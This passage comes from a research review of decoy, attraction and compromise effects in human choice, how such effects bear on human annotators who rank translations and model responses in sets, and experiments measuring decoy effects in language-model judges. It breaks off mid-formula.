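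The size of the effect depended on the decoy's attributes. When the $1.80 beer was the target, a decoy at the same price with a rating of 40 or 30 widened the range of quality, on which the target is weak. Such decoys added 13 points. A decoy at $2.20 with a rating of 50 widens neither range, and decoys of that kind added only 4 points, which was not statistically significant. This seems to favour the range account over the reasons account, since the target beats both kinds of decoy outright. But the decoys that widened the range twice as much worked no better than the moderate ones, so Huber and colleagues concluded that range alone can't explain the effect.

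Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again with the decoys removed. Among these same students, the target's share was 56 per cent with the decoy and 53 per cent without it, a much smaller difference than between groups. Huber and colleagues suspected that students were repeating their earlier answers. Leaving out the few cases where a student picked the decoy, there were 541 pairs of choices, and 109 contained a reversal. In 69 the student preferred the target only when the decoy was present, and in 40 only when it was absent. If the decoy had no effect, reversals should have been about equally common in both directions. The excess of 29 is about 5 per cent of the pairs. Counting every reversal, with no allowance for a noise floor, would have put the effect at 20 per cent.

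*Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) is the main test of the compromise effect. In it, 372 marketing students chose from sets of products that traded one attribute against another. For example, a calculator with 16 functions and a 3 per cent chance of needing repair was sometimes the middle option and sometimes the simplest and most reliable of three. It received 48 per cent of choices when it was in the middle and 26 per cent when it was at the end. Across 11 such comparisons, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was the middle one. Nine of the differences were significant, one of them only at the 10 per cent level. One mouthwash received 47 per cent of choices as the middle option, but 11 per cent at one end and 52 per cent at the other.

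The cleanest of these tests asked students to choose between two calculator batteries, one that lasted 12 hours and one that lasted 14 but was more likely to corrode. A third battery was listed but out of stock. When the out-of-stock battery lasted 10 hours, which put the 12-hour battery in the middle, 66 per cent chose the 12-hour battery. When the out-of-stock battery lasted 16 hours, 40 per cent did. Nobody could choose the third battery, so the 26-point difference is a change in how people ranked the same two options.

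Simonson also tested the idea that people pick what they can defend. He told half of the students that their choices would appear under their names and that the class might ask for a justification. In this group, the attraction effect for beers and cars was 17 points larger on average. The share choosing a $1.90 beer was 33 points higher when the decoy was inferior to that beer than when it was inferior to the rival, compared with 16 points among students promised confidentiality. The compromise effect hardly grew, although it had grown in a pilot study with 147 students. An annotator who expects a supervisor to review each ranking is more like the students who might have to justify their choices than those promised confidentiality.

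### Numbers, pictures and prose

For about 30 years, nearly all demonstrations of the attraction effect described the options in a small table of numbers, as Huber and colleagues had. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies in which people could see or taste the options, such as jelly beans, fruit, hotel rooms and films, and found no significant attraction effect in any. In one study, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and some also tasted a half-strength grape version. The normal grape's share fell from 53 to 39 per cent when the weaker version was included, whereas the attraction effect would have raised it. The fall narrowly missed significance.

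Jelly beans differ in many ways from beers in a price table, so Frederick and colleagues also presented the same kind of choice in several formats. They showed the chance of winning a gamble as either a percentage or the shaded part of a wheel, and a television's picture quality as either a rating or a photograph. They also repeated older studies that described orange juice and restaurants in words.

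| Target | How people learned its quality or odds | Share without decoy | Share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble for $33 | percentage | 21% | 37% |
| Gamble for $33 | shaded wheel | 34% | 35% |
| $350 television | rating | 33% | 57% |
| $350 television | photograph | 53% | 35% |
| $1.20 orange juice | rating | 26% | 56% |
| $1.20 orange juice | rating and description | 14% | 26% |
| $1.20 orange juice | description only | 26% | 22% |
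| Restaurant with good food and bad service | description only | 47% | 49% |

Their summary covers 37 comparisons from 38 studies. The effect was significant in four of the five that used only numbers, in two of the five that added pictures or words to a full set of numbers, and in none of the other 27. Some of the significant results are less solid than others. When they repeated the television study with about 4,000 web users, the target's share in the numerical version fell from 29 to 28 per cent, and an effect appeared only after they subtracted an estimate of how many people had answered at random. In the orange juice study, the target was always in the middle of the page when the decoy was present, so its position may explain some of the gain.

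The restaurant study is the closest of these to judging text. In Sankar Sen's original 1998 study, people read short descriptions of the food and atmosphere at two or three restaurants, and adding a decoy seemed to raise the target's share from 38 to 61 per cent. But Sen had excluded everyone who chose the decoy, which was 18 of the 46 people who saw it. With them included, the target's share is about 37 per cent, almost the same as without the decoy, and it rises only relative to its competitor's share. The economist Castillo points out that researchers have used the name "attraction effect" for two different findings, only one of which violates regularity. Sen's result could at most be the other one. Frederick and colleagues found neither effect when they ran the study with 199 people.

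In a second challenge that year, Yang and Lynn's *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports 91 attempts to produce the effect, using 23 classes of product and 73 different sets. Only 11 gave a reliable effect, significantly fewer than the studies' statistical power would predict. At the usual threshold, about five of 91 tests would be significant by chance, so 11 is above chance, but not by much. When meaningful verbal descriptions or pictures distinguished the options, the effect appeared no more often than expected by chance.

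### What both sides accept

Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014. In a passage that Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) quote, they say that a decoy will have little effect on someone who clearly prefers the target or the competitor, and that it matters when preferences are weak, for instance because the product is unfamiliar. They say the effect also requires that people notice that the target beats the decoy and don't treat the decoy as a serious rival. Most people already know whether they prefer grape or cherry, so adding a diluted grape option should have little effect on their choice. By this reasoning, many of the failures are to be expected.

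Simonson's *Vices and virtues of misguided replications* makes a similar but sharper reply. He argues that a decoy competes with the other influences on a choice, so it is unsurprising when stronger ones outweigh it. He maintains that the effect often appears in well-designed studies and in real markets, particularly where price is one of the attributes. He faults Frederick and colleagues for replicating earlier studies too loosely, and says that most of Yang and Lynn's studies did not properly test the effect.

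Both sides accept that decoys work on people who compare short tables of numbers and often fail elsewhere. They disagree about which of these situations is normal. The replies are reasonable, but if the effect needs weak preferences, a visible dominance relation and a decoy nobody wants, any failure is easy to explain away afterwards by saying that one of these was missing. Crosetto and Gaudeul note that the literature had only studied people who were close to indifferent between the two main options, which leaves open how fast the effect fades as one option becomes better than the other.

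Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, suspected that the attraction effect depends on whether people perceive an attribute as more or less of something, rather than on whether it is shown as a number or a picture. People can see one bottle as twice as big as another, for example, but they don't see a green bottle as twice as coloured as a red one. All but one of the experiments were preregistered, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis after seeing the results.

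In the first, about 1,500 people chose between photographs of a large, expensive bottle of olive oil and a small, cheap one. Adding a partly full large bottle raised the share who chose the full large bottle from 42.5 to 69.9 per cent, and adding a partly full small bottle raised the share who chose the full small one from 57.5 to 80.1 per cent. These gains are far bigger than those of 1982, and participants saw no numbers on the bottles. Theatre seats at different distances from two speakers, pool tables with winning areas of different sizes, and photo prints of different sizes and sharpness also produced attraction effects. For scatterplots, *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016), from the French research group Aviz, reports good evidence of the effect in two crowdsourced experiments and an inconclusive result in a third.

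The effect reversed with colours, typefaces and shapes, which researchers call a repulsion effect. When people chose a logo for a start-up, adding a badly spaced logo in the same typeface as the target cut the target's share from 55 to 46 per cent. When they chose an arrow sign, adding a distorted arrow in the target's colours cut the target's share from 40.3 to 31.5 per cent. Only two of the people who saw the distorted arrow chose it, so it had not just taken votes from the target, as a near-duplicate would. Brendl and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that people see the target and its flawed lookalike as two examples of one kind, and that the flaw makes both less appealing. There were only three experiments, but they had about 6,000 participants in total, and the Kool-Aid result was in the same direction.

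### Shapes with a right answer

Choices between products have no correct answer, so switching can't be called a mistake. Trueblood and colleagues (2013) instead used a task with a correct answer. They asked 49 students to pick the largest of three rectangles in 720 trials each. In most trials, two rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and the third, the decoy, was a slightly smaller version of one of them. A narrower decoy raised the share of choices for the rectangle it resembled by about 2 percentage points. A shorter decoy had no significant effect, and one that was both narrower and shorter had a small, barely significant effect. Frederick and colleagues tried a similar task online with 179 attentive participants and found no attraction effect, although they changed the layout and gave each person only 40 trials.

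Layout mattered a lot for shapes. Spektor and colleagues (2018) found repulsion instead of attraction when the shapes were not in a row. Evans and colleagues (2021) reversed the effect by placing the competitor between the target and its decoy. Brendl and colleagues tried the same separation with olive oil bottles and the attraction effect persisted, so preferences may be less sensitive to layout than judgments of size are. Designers of listwise prompts and annotation screens still have a reason to vary which responses are neighbours, and not only which comes first.

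Farmer (2016) lists attraction effects in gambles, movement planning, inference tasks and even slime moulds, so the effect can't be explained entirely by prices or by the wish to look reasonable in front of a class. It can still be small or unreliable in any one setting, as with the 2-point effect for rectangles.

### One at a time or side by side

The experiments above compare one set of options with another. Related experiments compare seeing two options together with seeing each alone, which is the difference between a pairwise comparison and a pointwise rating. In the best-known example, which the psychologist Christopher Hsee published in 1996, people imagined shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both would pay $27 on average for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller.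 People who saw only one would pay $20 for the larger and $24 for the smaller.

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Most people don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but they do know that a torn cover is bad. When they see two dictionaries side by side, they can easily compare the number of entries, and it starts to affect their judgment.

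Similarly, one response to a medical question might cover four possible causes but contain a clumsy sentence, while another covers two causes in faultless prose. An annotator who rates each alone may mark down the clumsy one and never notice what the polished one leaves out. Seeing them together should help the more complete response by exposing the omissions in the other. But a user normally reads only one response, so an annotator who sees two may also give weight to differences the user would never notice. Pairwise comparison is therefore not a neutral baseline for judging n-wise ranking, because the second response already provides context for the first.

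### From products to long texts

Each beer in these experiments has two attributes that the experimenter has already measured. An annotator who compares two 400-word answers has to decide what the attributes are, find them in the text and judge how good each answer is on each. Huber and colleagues expected in 1982 that more complicated options would weaken the effect of dominance because people would find it harder to spot. The results with prose descriptions fit that prediction. Frederick and colleagues asked people to rate the three orange juice descriptions from 0 to 100, and only 10 per cent gave ratings within 10 points of the original study's values of 70, 50 and 30. If people disagree that much about a dozen words on orange juice, a response that a developer considers a decoy will often not be one for the annotator.

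Some features of a text are magnitudes, such as its length and its number of headings or sources, and people can see these before reading a word. If Brendl and colleagues' distinction applies to text, which none of these experiments tested, one very long response in a set could shift preferences about length even when tone and style show no such effect. Huber and colleagues similarly thought that range effects might persist in complex choices, since people can see the range at a glance.

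Annotators may also create the missing numbers themselves, as InstructGPT's contractors did by scoring responses before ranking them. Frederick and colleagues tested three times whether people become susceptible to decoys after putting their own numbers on a picture or description. They did not for gambles or orange juice, but for televisions the target's share rose from 34 to 41 per cent among people who rated the pictures before choosing. One small effect in three tests is a weak reason to worry about scores, but it means we can't assume that scoring first makes a ranking independent of the set.

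Applying these results to full rankings raises a different problem, because most of the experiments record only each person's favourite. Someone who picks the third option doesn't reveal which of the other two they prefer. This matters little when the third option is a decoy that only 2 per cent of people choose, since nearly every first choice still reveals that preference. The problem is serious when the third option is popular, because votes can split as they did between "cat" and "feline". A full ranking would avoid this, so it would be better evidence than most of these experiments provide. It would also include comparisons between low-placed responses, about which studies of favourites provide little evidence.

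The condition of weak preferences probably carries over best to ranking model responses. Responses sampled from one model are often about equally good, and Huber, Payne and Puto expect a decoy to work when people can't choose between two options. The most obvious decoy would be a damaged version of one response, but the experiments with products don't show whether it would help or hurt the undamaged version. The undamaged version might gain because it is plainly better, as the full olive oil bottle did, or lose because it resembles the damaged one, like the logo that shared its typeface with a badly spaced one.

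## Human annotators who rank texts in sets

The longest record of people ranking texts in sets comes from machine translation. The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT) has run a yearly competition between translation systems since 2006. For about a decade, its organisers had annotators rank five translations of a sentence at a time, then split each ranking into ten pairs, as OpenAI later did with its contractors' rankings. *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) examined the 2010 rankings, mainly those for English to Czech. *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order* (Lopez, 2012) extended that analysis to 25 tasks from 2010 and 2011.

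### Five translations on one screen

Each annotator saw a source sentence, a human reference translation and five candidates, and gave every candidate a rank from 1 to 5, with ties allowed. The organisers drew the candidates at random from the competing systems. They also hid the human reference among these systems to detect annotators who clicked at random, since they would not consistently rank it highly. Across eight language pairs, the hidden reference beat or tied the other candidate in 96 per cent of comparisons.

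Annotators agreed much less about the machine translations. Bojar and colleagues measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.44 between annotators and 0.60 between an annotator's first and second judgments of the same pair, excluding comparisons with the reference. Since the formula sets chance agreement at one third, two annotators gave the same verdict about 63 per cent of the time, and an annotator repeated their own verdict about 73 per cent of the time. A change from a win to a tie counts as a different verdict.

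The 27 per cent may include some choice-set effects as well as random noise, because the other three translations may have changed when some pairs were shown again. The organisers repeated sentences across screens but drew the systems at random.

Some of the variation in rankings is certainly noise. In one case, two systems had produced exactly the same Czech sentence, and an annotator who ranked the two copies together twice gave them ranks 2 and 5 the first time and 5 and 4 the second. Agreement between annotators was reasonably high only for sentences of up to 10 words, and the median sentence had 20. Bojar and colleagues recommended showing fewer translations at once when sentences are long, and a contractor who ranks nine chatbot responses has far more to read than these annotators did.

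Ties made up 16.8 per cent of the comparisons, and the official score counted a tie as a win. This helped systems that resembled others. CU-BOJAR, which shared its underlying software with several competitors, scored 65.6 against 62.1 for the commercial system PC-TRANS. When only outright wins counted, PC-TRANS led by 49.4 to 45.0. Near-duplicates can therefore raise each other's scores when judges rank everything and ties count as wins, whereas they would split the vote if judges chose a single favourite.

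### Stronger and weaker opponents

The official score was the share of a system's comparisons that it won or tied, regardless of the opponents. As a result, a system could beat another more often than it lost to it and still get a lower score. CU-BOJAR and another Czech system, CU-TECTO, appeared together in 81 rankings. CU-TECTO ranked higher in 37 of them and CU-BOJAR in 29, with 15 ties, yet CU-TECTO's official score was 60.1, more than five points below CU-BOJAR's.

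Lopez uses a small example to show how this can happen even if annotators are always consistent. Suppose systems A, B, C and D are listed from best to worst, and the better system wins every comparison. By chance, A is compared with B three times, C once and D twice. B is compared with C once and D once, and C is compared with D twice.

| System | Comparisons | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
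| A | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| B | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| C | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| D | 5 | 0 | 0% |

C finishes above B, although B ranked higher the only time the two were compared. This happens because B was compared with A three times, while C was compared with A only once. A choice-set effect would require annotators to rank B's translation above C's when A's was on the screen, and below it when D's was there instead. Here, no annotator has changed their mind about B and C, so this is not a choice-set effect.

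The remedies differ too. An analyst can correct for the strength of a system's opponents afterwards, for example by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which gives more credit for beating a strong system than a weak one. By 2016 WMT was using TrueSkill, which does something similar. But these methods assume that a system's strength stays the same whatever it is compared with, so they can't correct an annotator's judgment of a text when the other texts in the set have changed that judgment.

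Bojar and colleagues also looked for signs that being compared with the hidden reference had lowered systems' scores. The correlation between how often a system shared a screen with the reference and its official score was −0.43 for English to German but +0.34 for Spanish to English, and only −0.11 overall. They still advised sampling the reference less often. Lopez objected that removing it would not solve the problem, since a system could be just as unlucky in being compared with the strongest commercial systems.

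Lopez instead searched for the order of systems that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgments. Over the 25 tasks, these orders contradicted 396 judgments, compared with 1,140 for the official score and 979 for Bojar and colleagues' proposed formula, which ignores ties. In the 2011 English–Czech task, one system had beaten every other system head to head, but the official score put it third.

In 16 of the 25 tasks, the pairwise results contained cycles, so no order fitted all of them. These results pool different sentences and different people, so cycles can appear even if every annotator is consistent. The pairwise judgments were also inferred from larger rankings rather than made directly. Lopez lists this as a possible source of error but did not test whether it mattered.

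Bojar and colleagues came closer to testing for a choice-set effect by having six people compare CU-BOJAR and CU-TECTO directly on the 63 sentences behind those 81 rankings. CU-BOJAR won 125 comparisons and CU-TECTO 118, a slight reversal of the result from the sets of five. However, all six people agreed on only 24 per cent of the sentences, and two of them were the systems' main developers. The 37 to 29 lead in the sets of five is also well within what chance could produce. The reversal is therefore not evidence of a choice-set effect, but the test was too small to rule one out.

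### From ranking to rating

In 2016 WMT tried out direct assessment, in which annotators score one translation at a time from 0 to 100. It became the main format in 2017, after its results correlated highly with those of the rankings. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) gives two reasons for the change. A ranking doesn't show how close the best system is to a perfect translation, and the organisers hoped that rating translations singly would stop a system's result from depending on which other systems it was compared with.

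This worked only in part, because of how WMT adjusted for strict and lenient annotators. It subtracted each annotator's average from their scores and divided the result by their standard deviation, which can't distinguish a strict annotator from a batch of bad translations. In Knowles's example, a translation scores 50 in a batch of four. Its adjusted score is 0 if the other three scores are 25, 50 and 75, 0.39 if they are 0, 25 and 75, and −0.39 if they are 25, 75 and 100.

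To see how much this mattered, Knowles recalculated the rankings from 2018 to 2020 as if nobody had rated the human translations. In rankings based on isolated sentences, nearly every batch included all the systems, and the groups of systems that differed significantly changed in only 1 of 21 cases. Later batches contained longer stretches of a document and so had room for fewer systems, and the groups changed in 12 of 25 cases. The annotators' original scores for the remaining systems stayed the same, so a system's ranking could still depend on whether its opponents were strong or weak, which the protocol was meant to prevent.

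Context may also change how annotators judge texts they rate one at a time. WMT's organisers wrote that judges adjust their use of the scale to the quality they generally see. An annotator who has just read ten poor translations may give the next one a higher score than it would have got after ten good ones. Showing one text at a time may not prevent this, because the annotator still remembers the earlier texts.

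### The same texts under different protocols

Several studies have had people judge the same texts under more than one protocol. Their results show how much the protocol matters, but none isolates the effect of the candidate set.

Novikova and colleagues (2018), in *RankME*, collected judgments of 300 short texts that three systems had generated from structured data. Crowd workers scored each text on a six-point scale, with a number relative to a reference text, or with such a number while ranking the three systems' texts together. When workers judged only overall quality, agreement between them was 0.41 with the scale, 0.60 with relative numbers and 0.68 with ranking, where 1 is perfect. When they judged three criteria in one task, agreement fell to 0.02, 0.22 and 0.10, so the benefit of ranking depended on what else the workers had to do. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018) describes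 a larger use of the method, with 4,239 rankings of five texts for naturalness and 2,979 for quality.

High agreement among annotators does not show that their judgments are independent of the set. If a decoy pushes every annotator toward the same text, they will agree more, but the recorded preference will depend on the decoy.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared pointwise ratings from 1 to 7 with pairwise comparisons, which they call rankings. The two protocols gave different results for about 59 per cent of 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot model. In 45 per cent of all pairs, one protocol produced a tie and the other a winner, and in 14 per cent the two protocols produced opposite winners.

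Different people worked on each protocol, so part of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement. Within the pairwise protocol, a fourth annotator agreed with the majority of three others 62.7 per cent of the time, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. The two protocols agreed 63.1 per cent of the time under the same scoring. Each protocol's result combined three people, and two such panels should agree more often than a panel and a single person, so the protocol probably does have some effect, but a much smaller one than the 59 per cent figure suggests.

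Bansal and colleagues also had annotators rate both responses from 1 to 7 while seeing them together. The preferences implied by these scores differed from those implied by separate ratings in 58 per cent of 500 pairs. This comparison is more relevant to choice-set effects because the scale was the same, but without repeated ratings under the same conditions, we can't tell how much of the difference is noise.

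The protocol also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings by GPT-3.5 and another on its pairwise comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the picks with a reference model's responses in pairs, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the responses one at a time, the comparison-trained model's gain was 4.3 points and the rating-trained model's was 5.0.

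Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, controlled for differences between people by having the same students rate responses singly and compare them in pairs, at different times and in a different order. The 33 graduate students judged 720 pairs of responses, with two students assigned to each pair. A student's ratings implied the same preference as their pairwise choice in 60 per cent of cases and the opposite preference in 12 per cent. Two different students agreed 54 per cent of the time when rating and 59 per cent when comparing. Correcting for chance shows more clearly that students agreed more with themselves than with each other, with a kappa of 0.50 between one student's ratings and pairwise choices and about 0.4 between two students using the same method.

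No student repeated the same task, so we don't know how much of the 40 per cent mismatch would have occurred even without a change of protocol. There is some evidence that the protocol changes more than the amount of noise, since the pairs that students disagreed on strongly under one protocol were mostly not the ones they disagreed on strongly under the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two tasks may measure related but different things, which fits Hsee's finding that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone.

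*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) reports the most careful of these comparisons. The same professional translators judged the same translations in three ways: marking the errors in one translation at a time, marking the errors in two translations side by side, and seeing two side by side and saying only which was better.

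| | One at a time, errors marked | Side by side, errors marked | Side by side, better one chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Ties were rarer when translators saw translations one at a time, because they often missed errors. When two Chinese–English translations contained the same error, translators marked it consistently only 27 per cent of the time if they saw the two separately, compared with 68 per cent if they saw them side by side. If a translator marks an error in one translation but misses it in the other, the result is a preference where there should be a tie. Seeing the second text changes the judgment for a good reason, as it did when the correct train time exposed a wrong one.

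One part of this study comes close to testing whether the same text is scored differently depending on what appears beside it. Translators marked errors in GPT-4's German translations twice, once next to a commercial system's translations and once next to human ones. GPT-4's average score was −0.29 beside the commercial system and −0.31 beside the human translations, where lower is better. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that side-by-side marking doesn't affect the absolute evaluation of a system. But the commercial and human translations were about equally good, with scores of −0.35 and −0.32, so there was little contrast to produce an effect. An average over 104 passages could also hide shifts in opposite directions. And scores for one fixed text don't show whether people would change their preference between two texts.

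### How firmly annotators hold their preferences

Huber, Payne and Puto expect decoys to work when people's preferences are weak. Two studies from 2026 suggest that annotators' preferences between model responses are often weak.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted an experiment in which people chose between photographs of faces and then failed to notice when the experimenter handed them the wrong one. Fifty people each chose the better response in 20 pairs. After four of the choices, Wu showed them the rejected response on the next page, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They raised no objection in 91 per cent of these 200 trials. Some wrote confident reasons that fitted only the rejected response.

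This doesn't show that 91 per cent of the preferences were meaningless, because the page showed only one response and people had to notice the swap from memory. Some gave reasons that fitted their original choice without mentioning that anything was wrong. In all, 40 per cent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. More importantly, the experiment does not measure a choice-set effect, because everyone chose between the same two responses and the swap came after the choice. Wu tested whether people recognise their own decision, not whether a third response would have changed it.

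Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two existing datasets for annotators who contradicted themselves. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot responses on a 100-point scale, they found 683 cases where one person rated nearly identical exchanges. In 20 per cent of these cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

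Ghafouri and colleagues then removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, which reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of the prompts. The remaining annotators tended to rate prompts as more harmful, so the inconsistency was not just random noise around the same average. As in Lopez's example, nobody had revised a judgment; the majority changed because different people were voting.

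The analysis varies the occasion, the wording and the panel, but does not consider what other texts an annotator could see. It is useful for research on choice-set effects mainly because it shows how much judgments can vary for other reasons.

### Two fixed responses and a changing third

None of these studies asked human annotators to rank the same two model responses while varying the third. The WMT data may contain this comparison by chance, since the organisers drew the five systems at random. They also released the judgments, so an analyst could look for pairs of translations that appeared once alongside strong translations and once alongside weak ones. Any one pair of systems has few such repeats, so the analyst would have to pool many pairs of systems. For example, the 81 rankings of CU-BOJAR and CU-TECTO covered 63 sentences, which leaves at most 18 repeats.

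An experiment designed to test for choice-set effects would start with prompts for which people are nearly split between responses A and B. Half of the annotators would rank A, B and a damaged copy of A, perhaps with one wrong fact added. The other half would rank A, B and a similarly damaged copy of B. Every set would have three responses of about the same length, and the damaged copy would appear equally often in each position. The experiment would compare the share of annotators in each group who rank A above B. A higher share in the first group would be an attraction effect, and a lower one would be the repulsion that Brendl and colleagues found with logos.

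Each group would need about 1,600 independent rankings to detect a change from 50 to 55 per cent at the usual thresholds (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect). A change from 50 to 60 per cent would take about 400 per group. Both numbers would rise if the data included several rankings from one annotator or of one prompt, because those are not fully independent. Each prompt would also need enough rankings to show whether a damaged copy helps the original on some prompts and hurts it on others, since the two effects could cancel out in the average.

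After a few weeks, some annotators should rank the same set again, to measure how often rankings change when the set doesn't, while others rank the set with the other damaged copy. The experimenters could then compare the number of reversals in each direction, as Huber and colleagues did with their students.

To find out whether a reversal is legitimate, the experimenters could use facts that are easy to check and ask annotators afterwards which statements in A and B are true. If an annotator ranks B lower but gives the same answers about its facts as before, they have probably reacted to the other texts in the set.

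## Language models tested with added and swapped options

Testing how a third response affects the judgment between two others would take thousands of human rankings. The same test is cheap with an AI judge. Rajput and colleagues paid $6.79 for 299,463 calls to a commercial model. An AI judge also keeps no memory between calls, so researchers can show the same judge every version of the set. But most such tests have used options much simpler than model responses.

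### Products, job candidates and medical articles

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) gave language models the kind of choice that Huber and colleagues gave students in 1982. The options were frying pans, phones, cars and properties, each with a price and a quality rating. The decoy was an option that was worse than the target, one of the two main products. The researchers used every order of the options and measured how many percentage points the target's share rose when the decoy was present.

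| Model | Dearer product is the target | Cheaper product is the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (DaVinci) | −15 | −17 |
| GPT-3.5 (DaVinci-003) | −2 | +8 |
| T5 | +2 | −15 |
| Flan-T5 | −18 | +20 |
| Mistral 7B | +3 | −5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | +24 | −3 |
| GPT-4 | +38 | +5 |

Zero is the wrong baseline for some of these figures. DaVinci almost always picked whichever option came last. A model that did only this would pick the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, which gives a score of −17 even if the decoy has no effect. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that training models to follow instructions strengthens their biases. But for decoys, part of the rise from DaVinci to DaVinci-003 could be because the newer model had started to respond to the content of the options.

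The negative score for Flan-T5 has a different cause. Without a decoy, the model chose the more expensive product nearly every time, so its share could hardly rise. When the decoy was even more expensive, the model sometimes switched to it. The decoy was worse judged by its price and rating, but Flan-T5's choices didn't reflect that. GPT-4's 38-point gain is far above the 9-point average for the students tested in 1982. But an attraction effect should help whichever product is better than the decoy, and GPT-4's 5-point gain for the cheaper product was not significant.

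In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) found a more consistent effect. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as recruiters for six jobs. In their nursing example, candidate A has three years of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, B has six and three, and C has two and five. C has less experience than A in both areas, but less than B only in clinical decision-making. They averaged results over all six orders of the candidates, reading GPT-3.5's probabilities directly and drawing 100 answers per order from GPT-4.

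The decoy raised the target's share for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five with GPT-4, which violates regularity. The exception was the mechanical engineer job, where the target still gained when the decoy had the same degree as the target. That result is weaker evidence, because Valkanova and Yordanov found it while trying every combination of qualifications for the decoy. In the same search, decoys that were worse than the target tended to help the target, those worse than the competitor tended to help the competitor, and those worse than both made little difference. So the mere presence of a third candidate doesn't explain the effect.

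GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect. It favored the target more when the third candidate made the target the most balanced of the three, and less when the third candidate was the most balanced. Adding a candidate who was better than the target but had no work permit also tended to help the target, though less consistently. Such candidates resemble Simonson's out-of-stock batteries, which affected people's choices even though they were unavailable.

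The decoy worked on GPT-3.5 only when its description used the same pronoun as the target's, "his" or "her", which has no bearing on the job. It may be easier to compare two candidates who match on something irrelevant. If the same is true of model responses, a flawed response might affect its neighbour more when both use the same headings or opening.

Valkanova and Yordanov also tried adding a warning to the prompt that explained the effect, gave an example and advised how to avoid it. On average, the warning made no significant difference. With GPT-4, it reduced or even reversed the effect for two jobs and slightly increased it for others. An average over six jobs could easily miss a moderate improvement, but a developer can't rely on a warning in the listwise prompt to remove the problem. Valkanova and Yordanov also point out that applicants might exploit the effect by sending in a second,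 worse CV.

Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, used text instead of short tables and ratings instead of choices. People and nine language models rated the credibility of medical articles, and the study compared the effect of adding a decoy article with that of adding a random one. Both conditions included a third article, which avoids the baseline problem in the product experiments. Both people and models showed a decoy effect, and it was more widespread among the models.

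Ratings also depend on what comes earlier in a batch. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), models scored batches of documents for relevance to a search. They tended to give four documents higher scores when the preceding four had low relevance than when the preceding four were highly relevant. The effect was stronger in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o than in two Llama 2 models, and on some topics it was absent or reversed. WMT's organisers had suspected a similar effect in their human judges. The effect is also a reason for caution with UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored four responses in one prompt.

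All of these models are now old. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Rather than adding options, they put a sentence about the shopper's situation before a choice between a standard and a premium product. For example, the shopper either wanted a treat or was making an ordinary purchase. Across five pairs of such cues, models on average chose the premium product more than twice as often after the cue that favoured it as after the other. Bigger models were not reliably less sensitive to the cues, and step-by-step reasoning sometimes made a model more sensitive.

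Some of this sensitivity is reasonable, since a shopper who wants a treat may prefer the better jam. The cues had the most influence where the model had no clear preference already, which is also where Huber, Payne and Puto expect decoys to work on people. A theory of human choice predicts that the model would become both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, but this happened in only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and cue. The cues changed the models' choices without consistently changing how they weighed price and quality, so explaining decoys by shifting weights may fit people better than it fits language models.

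### Adding one label to a list

In October 2026, Rajput and colleagues tested a model called Jev, which takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. They gave it messages from bank customers, requests to a digital assistant and news stories, with short topic labels as the options. They fixed their hypotheses, options and analysis before taking any measurements.

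For each text, A was the correct label and B the wrong label that Jev had rated highest in a preliminary run. Rajput and colleagues compared Jev's log-odds of A against B with and without a third label, C, among the options. They measured the shift on 647 texts, about a quarter of the total, where A and B each had a probability of at least 5 per cent, so the results describe only texts where both labels were plausible to begin with.

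Jev often gives slightly different probabilities for the same input, so some change would appear even if C had no effect. Averaging the size of the changes would turn this noise into an apparent shift. To avoid this, Rajput and colleagues ran every set twice and computed

$$y = (\Delta L)^2 - \frac{n_3^2 + n_2^2}{2},$$

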